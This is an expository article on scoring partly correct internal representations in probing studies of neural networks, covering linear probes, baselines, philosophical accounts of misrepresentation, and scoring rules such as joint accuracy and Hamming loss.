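# Scoring partially correct internal representations in probing studies of neural models

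## What a probe reads, and how a reading can be half right

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. Probing is a method for finding out what information those intermediate results carry. A researcher records the network's internal numbers while it processes an input, then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers alone, such as a word's part of speech or the kind of object in a picture. The method took shape in the mid-2010s in research on language and vision. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), it was modeled on neuroscience, where researchers decode what a subject perceives from recordings of brain activity.

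A probing result is usually reported as one number, the share of test inputs on which the probe predicts the property correctly. But an internal state can carry several pieces of information about the same scene or story, and some can be right while others are wrong. For example, the internal state of an image network may correctly represent an object as a cube but represent it as being on the right when it is on the left. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have worked, mostly separately, on how to describe and count such half-right states.

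### From activations to a probe

Each layer of a network computes a new set of numbers from those the previous layer produced. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one row of numbers per token. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, write a layer's rows as a table with one column per neuron. Each row is an activation, which is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. In many image networks, the positions form a grid over the picture. The last block of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each.

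The simplest probe is linear, meaning that it uses only a weighted sum of these numbers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed it as a general tool for image models. In their formulation the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ a table of weights, $b$ a list of constants, and softmax a function that converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Only $W$ and $b$ change when the researcher trains the probe. The network stays fixed, and Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places at once.

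To train a probe, a researcher runs inputs with known labels through the network, stores the activations and adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions fit the labels. A probe can also fit its training labels by memorising them, so researchers judge it by its accuracy on inputs that were not used in training. In *Holmes*, a benchmark of 208 probing datasets for language models, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) normally use 70% of a dataset to train the probe, 10% for development and 20% for the final test. They repeat the procedure five times with different random seeds.

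A linear probe tests whether information is available in a simple form, which is a stricter test than whether it is present at all. In ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's linear probe misclassified 99% of the validation images when trained on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block, and 31% after the last. The layers cannot add information about the image that the pixels lacked, but they rearrange it until a weighted sum can pick out the class. Low accuracy at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

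How the researcher prepares the activations also affects what a probe can read. Probes on the full activations of a large image network are enormous, so for ResNet-50 Alain and Bengio pooled the activations over the whole spatial grid, which reduced the last block from about 100,000 numbers to 2,048. Pooling discards much of the information about where things are in the image. This did not harm a probe for the object's class, but a probe for location could do badly on the pooled numbers even if the full activations encoded location.

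### High or low compared with what

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on a baseline, the score that an uninformative procedure would reach on the same test. The simplest such procedure always predicts the most common label. If the cube is on the left in 88 of 100 test pictures, a classifier that ignores the activations and always outputs "left" scores 88%, so a probe that scores 87.8% does no better than this baseline.

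An untrained network provides a harder test because its weights are random, so nothing a probe reads from it was learned by the network. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small untrained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that the random layers alone reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. A probe's 98% accuracy on the trained version of that network would therefore be very little evidence of what the network had learned.

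Researchers can also test the probe itself. In a control task, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang (2019), they train the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can get right only by memorising. Accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones is the probe's selectivity. Linear probes tend to be more selective than flexible ones, which is one reason many researchers prefer them even where a flexible probe is more accurate on the real labels.

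The right baseline depends on the property being probed. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) includes probes for moral distinctions in language models, where particular words might reveal the answer. One of its tests therefore requires the probe to outperform, by at least 10 percentage points, a classifier given only the words. Belinkov's point has become the accepted view: according to *Excess Separability* (2026), probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

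A study that probes several properties needs a separate baseline for each. If all options are equally common, guessing between left and right is correct half the time, and guessing among ten shapes is correct one time in ten. An accuracy of 60% is therefore much better than guessing for shape but only slightly better than guessing for side, and averaging the accuracies for the two properties hides this difference.

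### One scene, four outcomes

For the picture with a red cube on the left, an internal state could be right or wrong about the object's identity, its colour, its location, and perhaps its size or its distance from the camera. Each of these respects in which a state can be right or wrong is a content dimension. If a researcher trains one probe for identity and another for location and applies both to the activations for this picture, there are four possible outcomes.

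| Identity | Location | What the two probes read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | a cube on the left |
| right | wrong | a cube on the right |
| wrong | right | a sphere on the left |
| wrong | wrong | a sphere on the right |

The two middle rows are mixed cases. A mixed case is a single input on which the decoded content is right on at least one content dimension and wrong on at least one other. Adding colour as a third dimension gives eight possible outcomes, six of them mixed. The more dimensions a study scores, the more mixed outcomes are possible.

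Chance also affects the counts in this table. Suppose the activations encode the object's identity perfectly but contain no information about its side. The location probe must still output something, and if left and right are equally common, it will be correct on about half the pictures. Those pictures fall in the top row, and the rest fall in the second, where they look like cases of a known object in the wrong place. But the network never represented the cube as being on the right. The probe output a location that the activations didn't contain, which is a probe error and not a false content of the model. A raw count of mixed cases therefore needs a baseline, just as a raw accuracy does.

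### Where the wrong part can lie

The mixed cases that researchers have studied differ in what is wrong. In the simplest, one dimension has a wrong value. An object may be correctly decoded as a cube but in the wrong position, or the activations may encode a distance, as they should, but the decoded value is 40 kilometres when the true one is 400. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a human example. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. The person has identified the right object but misjudged its location. Baker and colleagues point out that this person's visual state still carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's. A probe trained on enough examples from such a person, with the true positions as labels, could learn the flip and score well. Deciding whether the state itself misrepresents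 the world therefore requires some standard besides what a probe can decode.

When a picture contains more than one object, a representation can also have errors in binding, the information about which features belong to which object. Suppose the picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, but the decoded content is a blue cube and a red sphere. A researcher who checks only whether the activations register something red, something blue, a cube and a sphere will mark all four correct and miss the error. The researcher has to check each object separately to see that each is partly correct, with the right shape and the wrong colour. The same error can occur in text, where a language model may attach one person's job or home to another.

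Other internal states have many parts, only some of which are wrong. For example, a story may say where each of five people is, and a set of probes may recover four of the locations. Each fact counts as a content dimension, so the interesting questions are how many facts are wrong and which ones. The one error might be random, or the network might regularly lose the location of whichever person the story mentions first. The fifth location might also be out of date, having been correct two sentences earlier.

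### Same average, different fault

These distinctions matter in practice because quite different failures can produce the same average. For example, probes might read identity and location from three networks on 100 test pictures. In network A, they read identity correctly on all 100 and location on 60. In network B, they read each correctly on 80, and both fail on the same 20 pictures. In network C, they also read each correctly on 80, but no picture has both errors. The average over the two dimensions is 80% in all three networks.

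Network A has a severe location problem, since its score of 60 is not far above the 50 that guessing would give. More pictures of cubes will probably not help. A more useful step is to find out at which layer position information is lost, or whether the network ever encoded it. Network B gets 80 pictures fully right and 20 fully wrong. The obvious step is to look at those 20, which may be dark or cluttered, and train on more like them. Network C gets 60 pictures fully right and 40 half right. A robot that has to pick up a particular object could reach for the wrong thing or to the wrong side on those 40, twice as many pictures as with B. Separate accuracies for identity and location would reveal A's problem, but they would not distinguish B from C, because the two networks have the same pair of figures. Telling them apart requires scoring both dimensions together on each picture, for example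 with joint accuracy, the share of inputs on which every scored dimension is right.

A similar pattern appears in real data, at a coarser level. Waldis and colleagues compared language models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. They measured how often each model beat the others in the benchmark. Two tuned models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu-2, each scored 2% lower overall than the model it started from. But on morphology, the structure of words, Llama-2-Chat lost 8% and Tülu-2 gained 14%. These win rates cover whole datasets, so they don't reveal whether any single sentence was a mixed case, but they make it hard to treat models with equal totals as equivalent.

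### What probing studies usually report

Most probing studies train one probe per property and report one average for each. The field's definitions follow this pattern. In Belinkov's formal account, a probe maps activations to a single property, and the experiment measures performance on that property. Rocchetti and Ferrara define probing the same way. Waldis and colleagues reviewed 274 probing studies and found that 74% used classifiers. They used the same method in their own benchmark, where each dataset isolates one aspect of language, each probe learns one dataset, and each task gets one score.

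Two recent papers report probe results as accuracy. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* uses a yes-or-no linear probe at each layer and reports each probe's test accuracy. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) fits three linear classifiers to each model, at an early, a middle and a deep layer, and reports an accuracy for each dataset.

The most recent large review, *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), covers 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It compresses the results further by giving each of 147 probing-based studies one code for whether probing recovered syntactic information, failed to, or gave mixed results. ("Mixed" here describes a whole study, not mixed cases on single inputs.) By this count, 85% of the studies succeeded. The success rate hardly varied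 between grammatical phenomena, although the models' performance on those phenomena varied a good deal. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that successful probing is not, by itself, a reliable measure of how good a representation is.

Neither review gives a count of studies that score several properties together on the same inputs, so there is no exact figure for how rare the practice is, but the field does not ask for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists six standards for probing research, including control tasks, simple probes and stability across random seeds, but not joint scoring. Joint scoring takes little extra work when one dataset has labels for both properties, since the researcher only has to keep each probe's prediction for every input and fill in the four rows. If the labels for the two properties belong to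 different texts or pictures, nobody can reconstruct the mixed cases afterwards.

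## When an internal state counts as partly wrong

To count an activation as partly wrong, a researcher has to assume that it can be wrong about something. Most things that carry information cannot be. A fast heartbeat carries information about excitement because the two tend to occur together. When a fever speeds up a calm person's heart, that correlation fails, but the heartbeat is not wrong about the person's mood. An internal state can be wrong only if there is a standard that it fails to meet. Philosophers disagree about where that standard comes from, and about whether it applies to the state as a whole or to each part of its content.

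### Why a correlation cannot be mistaken

Baker and colleagues illustrate the problem with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. They suppose that an electrical outlet that looks a little like a face produces exactly the same response. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, this response represents "a face or something face-like" and is accurate for both faces and the outlet, even though it seems natural to say that the brain has mistaken the outlet for a face. Widening the category like this can make any error disappear. In the cube example, if the network's usual state for a cube on the left also occurs when the camera records a cube on the right through a mirror, one can say that the state represents "a cube on the left, or a cube on the right seen in a mirror".

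Baker and colleagues describe two ways to block this move. The first is based on the region's task. If the task is to identify other people, the region's response to the outlet is an error. The second is based on what the rest of the system can read. The activity for faces and outlets may differ, but if later stages take only a weighted sum that doesn't fully separate the two, they will treat some outlets as faces. The error therefore depends on what the information is for or on how the system reads it, and a correlation doesn't include either of these.

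### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into conditions that researchers can test with probes. She considers a system performing a task $D$, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The earlier layers turn an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and the later layers turn that activation into an output. The activations for all the inputs in the task form a pattern, $h(D)$. Harding suggests that this pattern represents a property $Z$, such as an object's location, if it meets three criteria:

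- **Information:** the pattern of activations bears information about $Z$.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for an input $s$ in the task.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a new theory. Philosophers of cognitive science already accept something like them, and she does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

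She measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about $Z$ before looking at the activations, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a probe predicts $Z$ well on new inputs, the difference is fairly large. But this quantity is defined only for the whole pattern. Harding points out that we can't ask how much a single activation reduces uncertainty in this sense, since a single message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. For a single input, she therefore measures information by how certain a given probe's prediction is, regardless of whether it is correct. If a probe gives a 99% probability to "right" for a cube on the left, the activation is highly informative relative to that probe, even though the prediction is wrong.

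The second criterion excludes information that the system does not use. An image classifier's activations might encode an object's location even if no later layer uses it. An error in the encoded location would then have no effect on later layers, so a wrong reading from a location probe would not show that the network had made a mistake.

On Harding's account, a representation is incorrect if the later layers, processing it in their usual way, treat the input as having a property it lacks. She gives a hypothetical example in which BERT, a language model, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. BERT may do this because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing only the part of the activation that represents "waltzes" as a verb, so that it represents a noun, should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. BERT could still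 represent the word's meaning and its place in the sentence correctly, and the representation would then be only partly wrong.

Harding also distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it. If the pattern carries no information about location, the state cannot be wrong about location, whatever a location probe outputs. A state that correctly identifies a cube but carries no information about its location is incomplete, not partly wrong.

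### Concepts and propositions

Information about a cube, about red and about the left does not yet form a claim that can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes decoding a concept, such as *cat*, from decoding a proposition, such as *the cat sat on the mat*. He illustrates why this matters with a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of its active concepts would be the same in both cases.

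A researcher cannot find a binding error from a list of concepts and has to decode propositions instead. Some probes decode propositions such as "this square of the Othello board holds a black tile", and others assemble propositions from names and attributes. It is less clear how far language models themselves build propositions out of simpler parts, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open question.

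A state can represent a false proposition without being wrong. Chalmers stresses that a system can have different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing it, supposing it or having it as a goal. A robot that has to move a red cube to the left might represent "the red cube is on the left" as its goal while the cube is still on the right. That state is not wrong, because a goal is supposed to differ from the present situation until the robot achieves it. Chalmers notes that probing applies to belief-like attitudes but does not obviously extend to goals. In studies of systems that plan and act, some apparent mixed cases could therefore be accurate representations of the system's goals.

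### One content or several

Suppose a network's state has the belief-like content "a red cube on the left", but the cube is on the right. Whether the state is entirely wrong or only partly wrong depends on how one divides up that content.

The simplest view treats the network's state as a single claim. Susanna Siegel's *The Contents of Perception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an influential view that defines the content of an experience by its accuracy conditions, the conditions under which the experience would be accurate. If a red fish looks blue to someone, many people judge the experience inaccurate, and the wrong colour alone is enough to make it so. By this standard, the network's state is inaccurate because the cube is not on the left, and it is just as inaccurate as a state that gets the shape, colour and place all wrong. This view supports scoring by joint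 accuracy.

On the other view, the state has several contents, each with its own accuracy condition. One is accurate if the object is a cube, another if it is red, and a third if it is on the left. The state is then right about two properties and wrong about one, which supports scoring each dimension separately. Harding's criteria fit this view well, since researchers apply them to one property at a time. She also emphasises that the same activations can carry several contents. For example, a language model's activations for "the man with the children" might represent both which nouns are singular and how the words fit together grammatically.

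But the separate contents have to be about the same object. Suppose the picture contains a blue cube on the left and a red sphere on the right. The claims "something is red", "something is a cube" and "something is on the left" are all true of it, although it contains no red cube.

Tyler Burge's account of perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) provides this connection. For Burge, a perceptual state picks out a particular object, roughly as the word "that" does, and attributes properties to it. It can pick out the right object and still attribute a wrong property. Siegel's entry describes such a case, in which someone sees a red fish in a mirror without realising there is a mirror. The fish seems to be in front of them but is really behind them. The person is seeing a real fish and is right that it is red, but wrong about where it is.

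The table applies three ways of dividing the content to a state that represents a red cube on the left.

| Content of the state | Picture with only a red cube, on the right | Picture with a blue cube on the left and a red sphere on the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One claim: there is a red cube on the left | false | false |
| Separate claims: something is red, something is a cube, something is on the left | right about colour and shape, wrong about place | right about everything |
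| Claims about one object: that thing is red, a cube and on the left | right about colour and shape, wrong about place | depends on which object the state is about |

The bottom right entry is the difficult one. If the state is about the cube, it is right about shape and place but wrong about colour, whereas if it is about the sphere, it is right only about colour. Scoring each dimension separately for a picture with several objects therefore requires deciding which object each decoded description refers to. The labels in the dataset are not enough to decide this, but a researcher could look for evidence by changing one object at a time to see which change alters the state.

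Harding's second criterion suggests a way to choose between one content and several. Suppose a network names the object in a picture and also points to it. If naming depends on the information about shape and pointing on the information about place, there is good reason to treat these as separate contents. Another network's only task might be to sound an alarm when a red cube is on the left. Its later layers might use a single yes-or-no signal, with no separate information about colour, shape or place. If that network sounds the alarm for a red cube on the right, it would be misleading to score its signal as partly correct for the object's colour and shape. The number of contents can therefore differ between networks, and perhaps between layers of the same network.

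If every cube in the training pictures was on the left, the network may have no separate representations of shape and place, and there may be no answer to whether its state is right about the shape and wrong about the place. Harding allows that when two properties are correlated in training, and researchers cannot change the information about one without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. This indeterminacy is less likely when shape and place vary independently in the training data.

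### Content and target

A state with a definite content can be right about one thing and wrong about another. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), the philosopher Robert Cummins distinguishes a representation's content from its target, which is the thing a system uses it to represent on a given occasion. An error is a mismatch between the two. For example, when a chess program stores a board position in the part of its memory reserved for the current position, the content is the stored position and the target is the position actually on the board. If the program stores the same position while considering a possible future move, the target is different, and a mismatch with the current board is no longer an error.

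When researchers choose the labels for scoring a probe, they also choose the target against which they judge the internal state. Suppose a story places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a language model's activations represent it as being in Rome. The state is correct if the target is the story and incorrect if the target is the real world. A single state can also be right about some targets and wrong about others. If Anna moves from the kitchen to the garden while Ben isn't looking, a state that places her in the kitchen is wrong about where she is, but right about where she was and where Ben thinks she is. If the labels give Anna's current location, a researcher could count a correct representation of Ben's belief as a mistake.

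### Degrees of accuracy

Cummins's distinction also allows for degrees of error, since content can match its target more or less closely. A proposition is either true or false, so if a city is 400 kilometres away, "the city is 399 kilometres away" and "the city is 40 kilometres away" are both false, although the first is a good estimate and the second is useless. In *Thinking with Maps* (2007), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that maps represent through spatial arrangement and lack the structure of sentences. Maps are easier to grade, because one that misplaces a town by one kilometre is more accurate than one that misplaces it by a hundred.

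An internal state may represent a scene in a map-like way. Williams and colleagues describe a family of theories that explain content by a structural correspondence between internal activity and the outside world, and they report that philosophers have applied such theories to language models. This correspondence can be close in some places and poor in others. Chalmers holds that map-like states can also be true or false, and that their content could be specified as a spatial structure or as a set of possible situations. A researcher can therefore ask both whether such a state is strictly accurate and how far off it is.

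Whether a case counts as mixed can depend on whether location is scored by side or by distance. If a cube is one centimetre left of the middle of a picture and the decoded location is one centimetre right of the middle, a left-or-right score marks the location as wrong. A distance score records an error of two centimetres, which is less than it would record for a decoded location on the correct side but ten centimetres from the cube.

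The number of errors in a map also depends on what one counts. Suppose an internal map shows five people in a building and puts one of them in the wrong room. Four of the five locations are correct, or 80%. But there are ten distances between pairs of people, and if the misplaced person is at the wrong distance from each of the other four, only six of those distances are correct, or 60%. Both figures are equally correct, and which one is useful depends on what the system has to do. It needs locations to find one person and distances to predict who can talk to whom.

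Combining errors on different dimensions is harder still, because no theory of content specifies how to weigh two centimetres of displacement against a wrong colour. Researchers who want a single graded score have to take the weights from the task, and ought to report the separate errors as well.

A state can also be uncertain, which is different from being slightly inaccurate. Siegel describes someone who hears a sound and can't tell whether it comes from a coyote or a baby. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that uncertain experiences have no accuracy conditions. Harding's framework avoids this conclusion by allowing a state to assign probabilities to the possible labels. With two labels, a state that gives the wrong one a 60% probability is closer to the truth than a state that gives it 99%. A probe that reports only the most likely label will still score them the same.

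### By whose standard

Someone could accept all these distinctions and still deny that the network has made a mistake by its own standard. Researchers say the network represents the cube's location incorrectly because they wanted it to represent locations correctly. But perhaps the network follows some other rule perfectly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, examine this problem with a task that involves two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple procedure for the task checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the faces match, and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues call such a procedure a causal abstraction of a network if a suitable translation exists between the two, so that interventions on the network have the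 effects that the procedure predicts. The core requirement is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the procedure, $i$ is a change to the network, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding change to the procedure, and $\tau$ translates the state of the network into the terms of the procedure.

Suppose a network follows this procedure almost perfectly, but for one pair of different faces it enters the state it normally enters when the faces match, and then gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the faces as being the same. If its state for the shapes is correct, this is a mixed case. The final answer is a poor guide to how much has gone wrong, because if the network had also been wrong about the shapes, the two errors would have cancelled out and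 the answer would have been right.

The objector can instead describe the same network as following a second procedure, which treats faces as matching if they are the same *or if they are this particular pair*. That procedure fits the network exactly, so on this description the network has misrepresented nothing. The same problem arose when the category was widened to include both faces and outlets, but this case is harder because the second description is strictly more accurate than the first.

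Geiger and colleagues consider several replies. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, making the simple procedure an ideal that the network moves towards. The simple procedure might also be a better explanation because it is simpler, or because simpler descriptions generally lead to better predictions. For example, if someone has learned to compare shapes and faces by the simple procedure, we would expect them to be able to compare arrows too. A list of exceptions would not support that prediction. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a state in the middle of a process seems able to misrepresent only if we can prefer one description over another that may fit better.

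The appeal to correction is weak in most probing studies, because the network is fixed and no longer learns from its errors. Its earlier training might provide the standard instead, but the replies from simplicity and prediction seem more useful in practice, and they work best when errors are rare. If a network gets the side right in 990 of 1,000 pictures, it is simpler to say that it represents the side and is wrong ten times than to build ten exceptions into what it represents. If it gets the side wrong in all 1,000, the simplest description may be that the state labeled "left" means "right".

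Whether that description is correct depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. Baker and colleagues suggest that the errors of the person in prism glasses can be seen as "misuse", where the state is usable but the system takes the wrong action based on it. If the person later learned to reach correctly without any change in the visual state, it would be hard to argue that the state had represented the wrong location.

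These replies also require some limit on how researchers match networks to procedures. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and coauthors showing that, under fairly weak conditions and with no restriction on the translation, every network implements every algorithm that solves its task. A researcher could then create or remove a misrepresentation by choosing a different translation. One common restriction is to allow only linear translations, but this makes an assumption about how networks store information.

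The objection is more specific for language models, because pre-training adjusts a model to predict the next word, and a model can do that well without being right about the world. If an author forgets that a character has left the room and has her speak there a page later, a model that still places her in the room may predict the text better than one that tracks her correctly. Chalmers finds it difficult to say whether the attitudes of such models are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks the models can represent at least the structure of the world. Later training stages have different objectives, which makes it even harder to identify a single standard that belongs to the model.

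Harding responds by specifying the task in advance and judging representations relative to it. This partly concedes the objection, because the researcher chooses the standard, but that choice does not determine the result. If the task is to report where the characters in a story are, it is an empirical question whether a model's activations carry that information, whether the model uses it, and whether correcting one character's location would improve its answer.

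## Scoring rules and what an average can hide

After deciding which contents to score and what to compare them with, a researcher marks each probe reading for each input as right or wrong. A scoring rule combines these marks into a number, and the most common rules discard the record of which errors occurred on the same input.

### The table behind the scores

Suppose a study scores $K$ content dimensions on $N$ inputs. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the reading of dimension $k$ is right for input $i$, and 0 if it is wrong. The usual scores are

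$$a_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_{ik}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} a_k, \qquad J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{k} c_{ik}$$

where $a_k$ is the accuracy for dimension $k$, $\bar{a}$ is the mean over the dimensions, and $J$ is joint accuracy. The product inside $J$ is 1 only if every mark for that input is 1.

With two dimensions, say identity with accuracy $a$ and location with accuracy $b$, these two figures and $J$ determine the whole table of outcomes:

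| | Location right | Location wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity right | $J$ | $a - J$ |
| Identity wrong | $b - J$ | $1 - a - b + J$ |

The mixed cases are in the top right and bottom left cells, and their share is $a + b - 2J$. Researchers can also compute a conditional accuracy. For example, the accuracy for location on only the inputs where identity is right is $J/a$.

No cell can be negative, and this limits the possible values of $J$:

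$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

Joint accuracy is highest when the errors overlap as much as possible and lowest when they overlap as little as possible. The mixed share is therefore at least the difference between $a$ and $b$, and at most the smaller of $a + b$ and $2 - a - b$. If a paper reports 95% accuracy for identity and 70% for location on the same pictures, between 25% and 35% of the pictures must be mixed cases, even if the paper does not report that share.

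### One thousand scenes

Suppose probes read identity correctly on 900 of 1,000 scenes and location correctly on 800. The mean accuracy is 85%, and the table shows three ways the errors could be arranged.

| Arrangement of errors | Both right | Identity only | Location only | Neither | Mixed cases | Location accuracy when identity is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest overlap | 800 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 88.9% |
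| Independent | 720 | 180 | 80 | 20 | 260 | 80.0% |
| Least overlap | 700 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 77.8% |

The number of mixed cases triples from the top row to the bottom row, while both separate accuracies and their mean stay the same. In the top row, whenever identity is wrong, location is wrong too, which might happen if 100 of the pictures were too dark to make out. In the bottom row, the probes never fail on both dimensions at once, which might happen if a layer had limited capacity and encoded only one of the two properties for some pictures.

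The middle row is the baseline. If errors on the two dimensions are unrelated, joint accuracy should be close to $a \times b$, and a researcher can test whether the number of fully correct scenes differs from the expected number by more than chance. With these accuracies and 1,000 scenes, that number would typically vary by about 4 around 720, so a count of 700 would be strong evidence that the two kinds of error tend to occur in different scenes. With 100 scenes, the expected count is 72 and the typical variation is a little over 1, so even the lowest possible count, 70, would be only weak evidence.

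A high conditional accuracy can have more than one explanation. In the top row, location accuracy is 88.9% when identity is right and zero when it is wrong. This could mean that the network works out where an object is only after recognising it, or that it encodes identity and location separately and both fail on dark pictures. A researcher can test the second explanation by comparing pictures of similar brightness and clutter.

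Psychologists who study human memory have used the same kind of table. *Mechanisms of feature binding in visual working memory are stable over long delays* (Brown, Kasem and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which twelve people saw six coloured bars at different angles. After one or four seconds, a dot marked where one bar had been, and the participants reported that bar's colour and then its orientation. Brown and colleagues estimated how often both reports came from memory, how often only one did, and how often both were guesses. They compared these shares with those expected if errors were independent or perfectly correlated.

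Errors in colour and orientation were largely independent when location was the cue, but errors in location and another feature were strongly correlated when participants had to report both. Brown and colleagues explain this with a model in which memory links an item's features only through their shared location. The four-way table therefore provided evidence about how the memories were organised that the separate error rates could not have provided.

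Their benchmark for perfect correlation averages the two success rates and sets the mixed share to zero. In the example, this would give 850 fully correct scenes, which is impossible because location is right on only 800. When the two accuracies differ, the upper bound, $\min(a, b)$, is a better benchmark for probing.

### More than two dimensions

The bounds extend to any number of dimensions:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k} a_k - (K-1)\Big) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min_k a_k$$

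If the probes in the example also read colour correctly on 90% of scenes, joint accuracy over all three dimensions can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It would be about 65% if the errors were independent.

A separate table for each pair of dimensions would not remove this uncertainty. Suppose that identity, colour and location are each right half the time, and that for every pair the four outcomes are equally common. Joint accuracy is 25% if every input has either no errors or exactly two, but zero if every input has either one error or three. The pairwise tables are identical in both cases, so researchers need to keep the complete set of marks for each input.

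With many dimensions, joint accuracy can be very low even when the readings are good. Consider a probing study of a board game that reads the contents of each of 64 squares with 95% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the chance of reading the whole board correctly is

$$0.95^{64} \approx 0.04$$

The average board would have only 3.2 wrong squares, and about 90% of boards would have five or fewer. The probes would need about 98.9% accuracy per square to get half of the boards entirely right. If the errors instead filled every square on 5% of boards, joint accuracy would be 95% with the same accuracy per square. The general bounds allow any joint accuracy from 0% to 95%.

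Counting mixed cases is not very informative for such a board either. With independent errors, about 96% of boards would be mixed, and a board with one wrong square would count the same as a board with sixty. It is more useful to report how many boards have each number of errors and which squares the probes misread most often.

### Hamming loss and subset loss

Machine learning researchers faced the same choice of scoring rules in multi-label classification, where a classifier can assign several labels to one item. A photograph might have the labels "beach", "dog" and "sunset". Two standard measures of error are Hamming loss, the average share of labels that are wrong, and subset 0/1 loss, the share of items with at least one wrong label. In the notation above,

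$$L_H = 1 - \bar{a}, \qquad L_S = 1 - J$$

In *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022), the Hamming score corresponds to mean accuracy, and exact match, also called subset accuracy, corresponds to joint accuracy.

The two losses limit each other. An item with at least one error has between 1 and $K$ wrong labels, so

$$L_H \;\le\; L_S \;\le\; K L_H$$

*Multi-label classification* (2020) uses the right-hand inequality to show that a classifier trained to reduce Hamming loss also has a guaranteed limit on its subset loss. The guarantee is weak when there are many labels. For the 1,000 scenes, Hamming loss is 15%, so subset loss must be between 15% and 30%. For the 64 squares, the upper limit is 320%, which is uninformative because subset loss can't exceed 100%.

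Hamming loss scores each label separately, so an almost correct answer gets almost full credit, while subset loss gives credit only when every label is correct. The choice of loss therefore affects which answer is best when the evidence is uncertain. Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* that a classifier has to capture the dependencies between labels to do well on subset loss, but can in theory ignore them for Hamming loss.

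For example, suppose a particular activation occurs for three kinds of scene: a cube on the right (45% of cases), a sphere on the left (35%), and a cube on the left (20%). The object is a cube in 65% of cases and is on the left in 55%. Separate probes for shape and position will therefore output "cube" and "left", although a cube on the left is the least common of the three scenes. A single probe for the whole scene would output "a cube on the right".

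| Reading | Entirely right | Half right | Entirely wrong | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate probes: cube, left | 20% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| One probe for the whole scene: cube on the right | 45% | 20% | 35% | 55% |

The activation is the same in both rows, but the share of mixed cases is four times higher with separate probes. Training one probe per property can therefore produce mixed cases that come more from the method than from the network. The two methods agree whenever one scene has a probability above 50%, because each of its properties must then also have a probability above 50%. Researchers can test for this problem by saving the probes' probabilities and checking whether the mixed cases are concentrated among uncertain readings.

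A single probe for whole scenes has to distinguish 160 combinations of ten shapes, eight colours and two sides, and many of these combinations will have few training examples. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, reject this option for grammar because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Instead, they train one linear probe with a separate yes-or-no output for each grammatical label, such as "singular" or "feminine". The probe predicts all the labels for a word together but does not model how they depend on each other.

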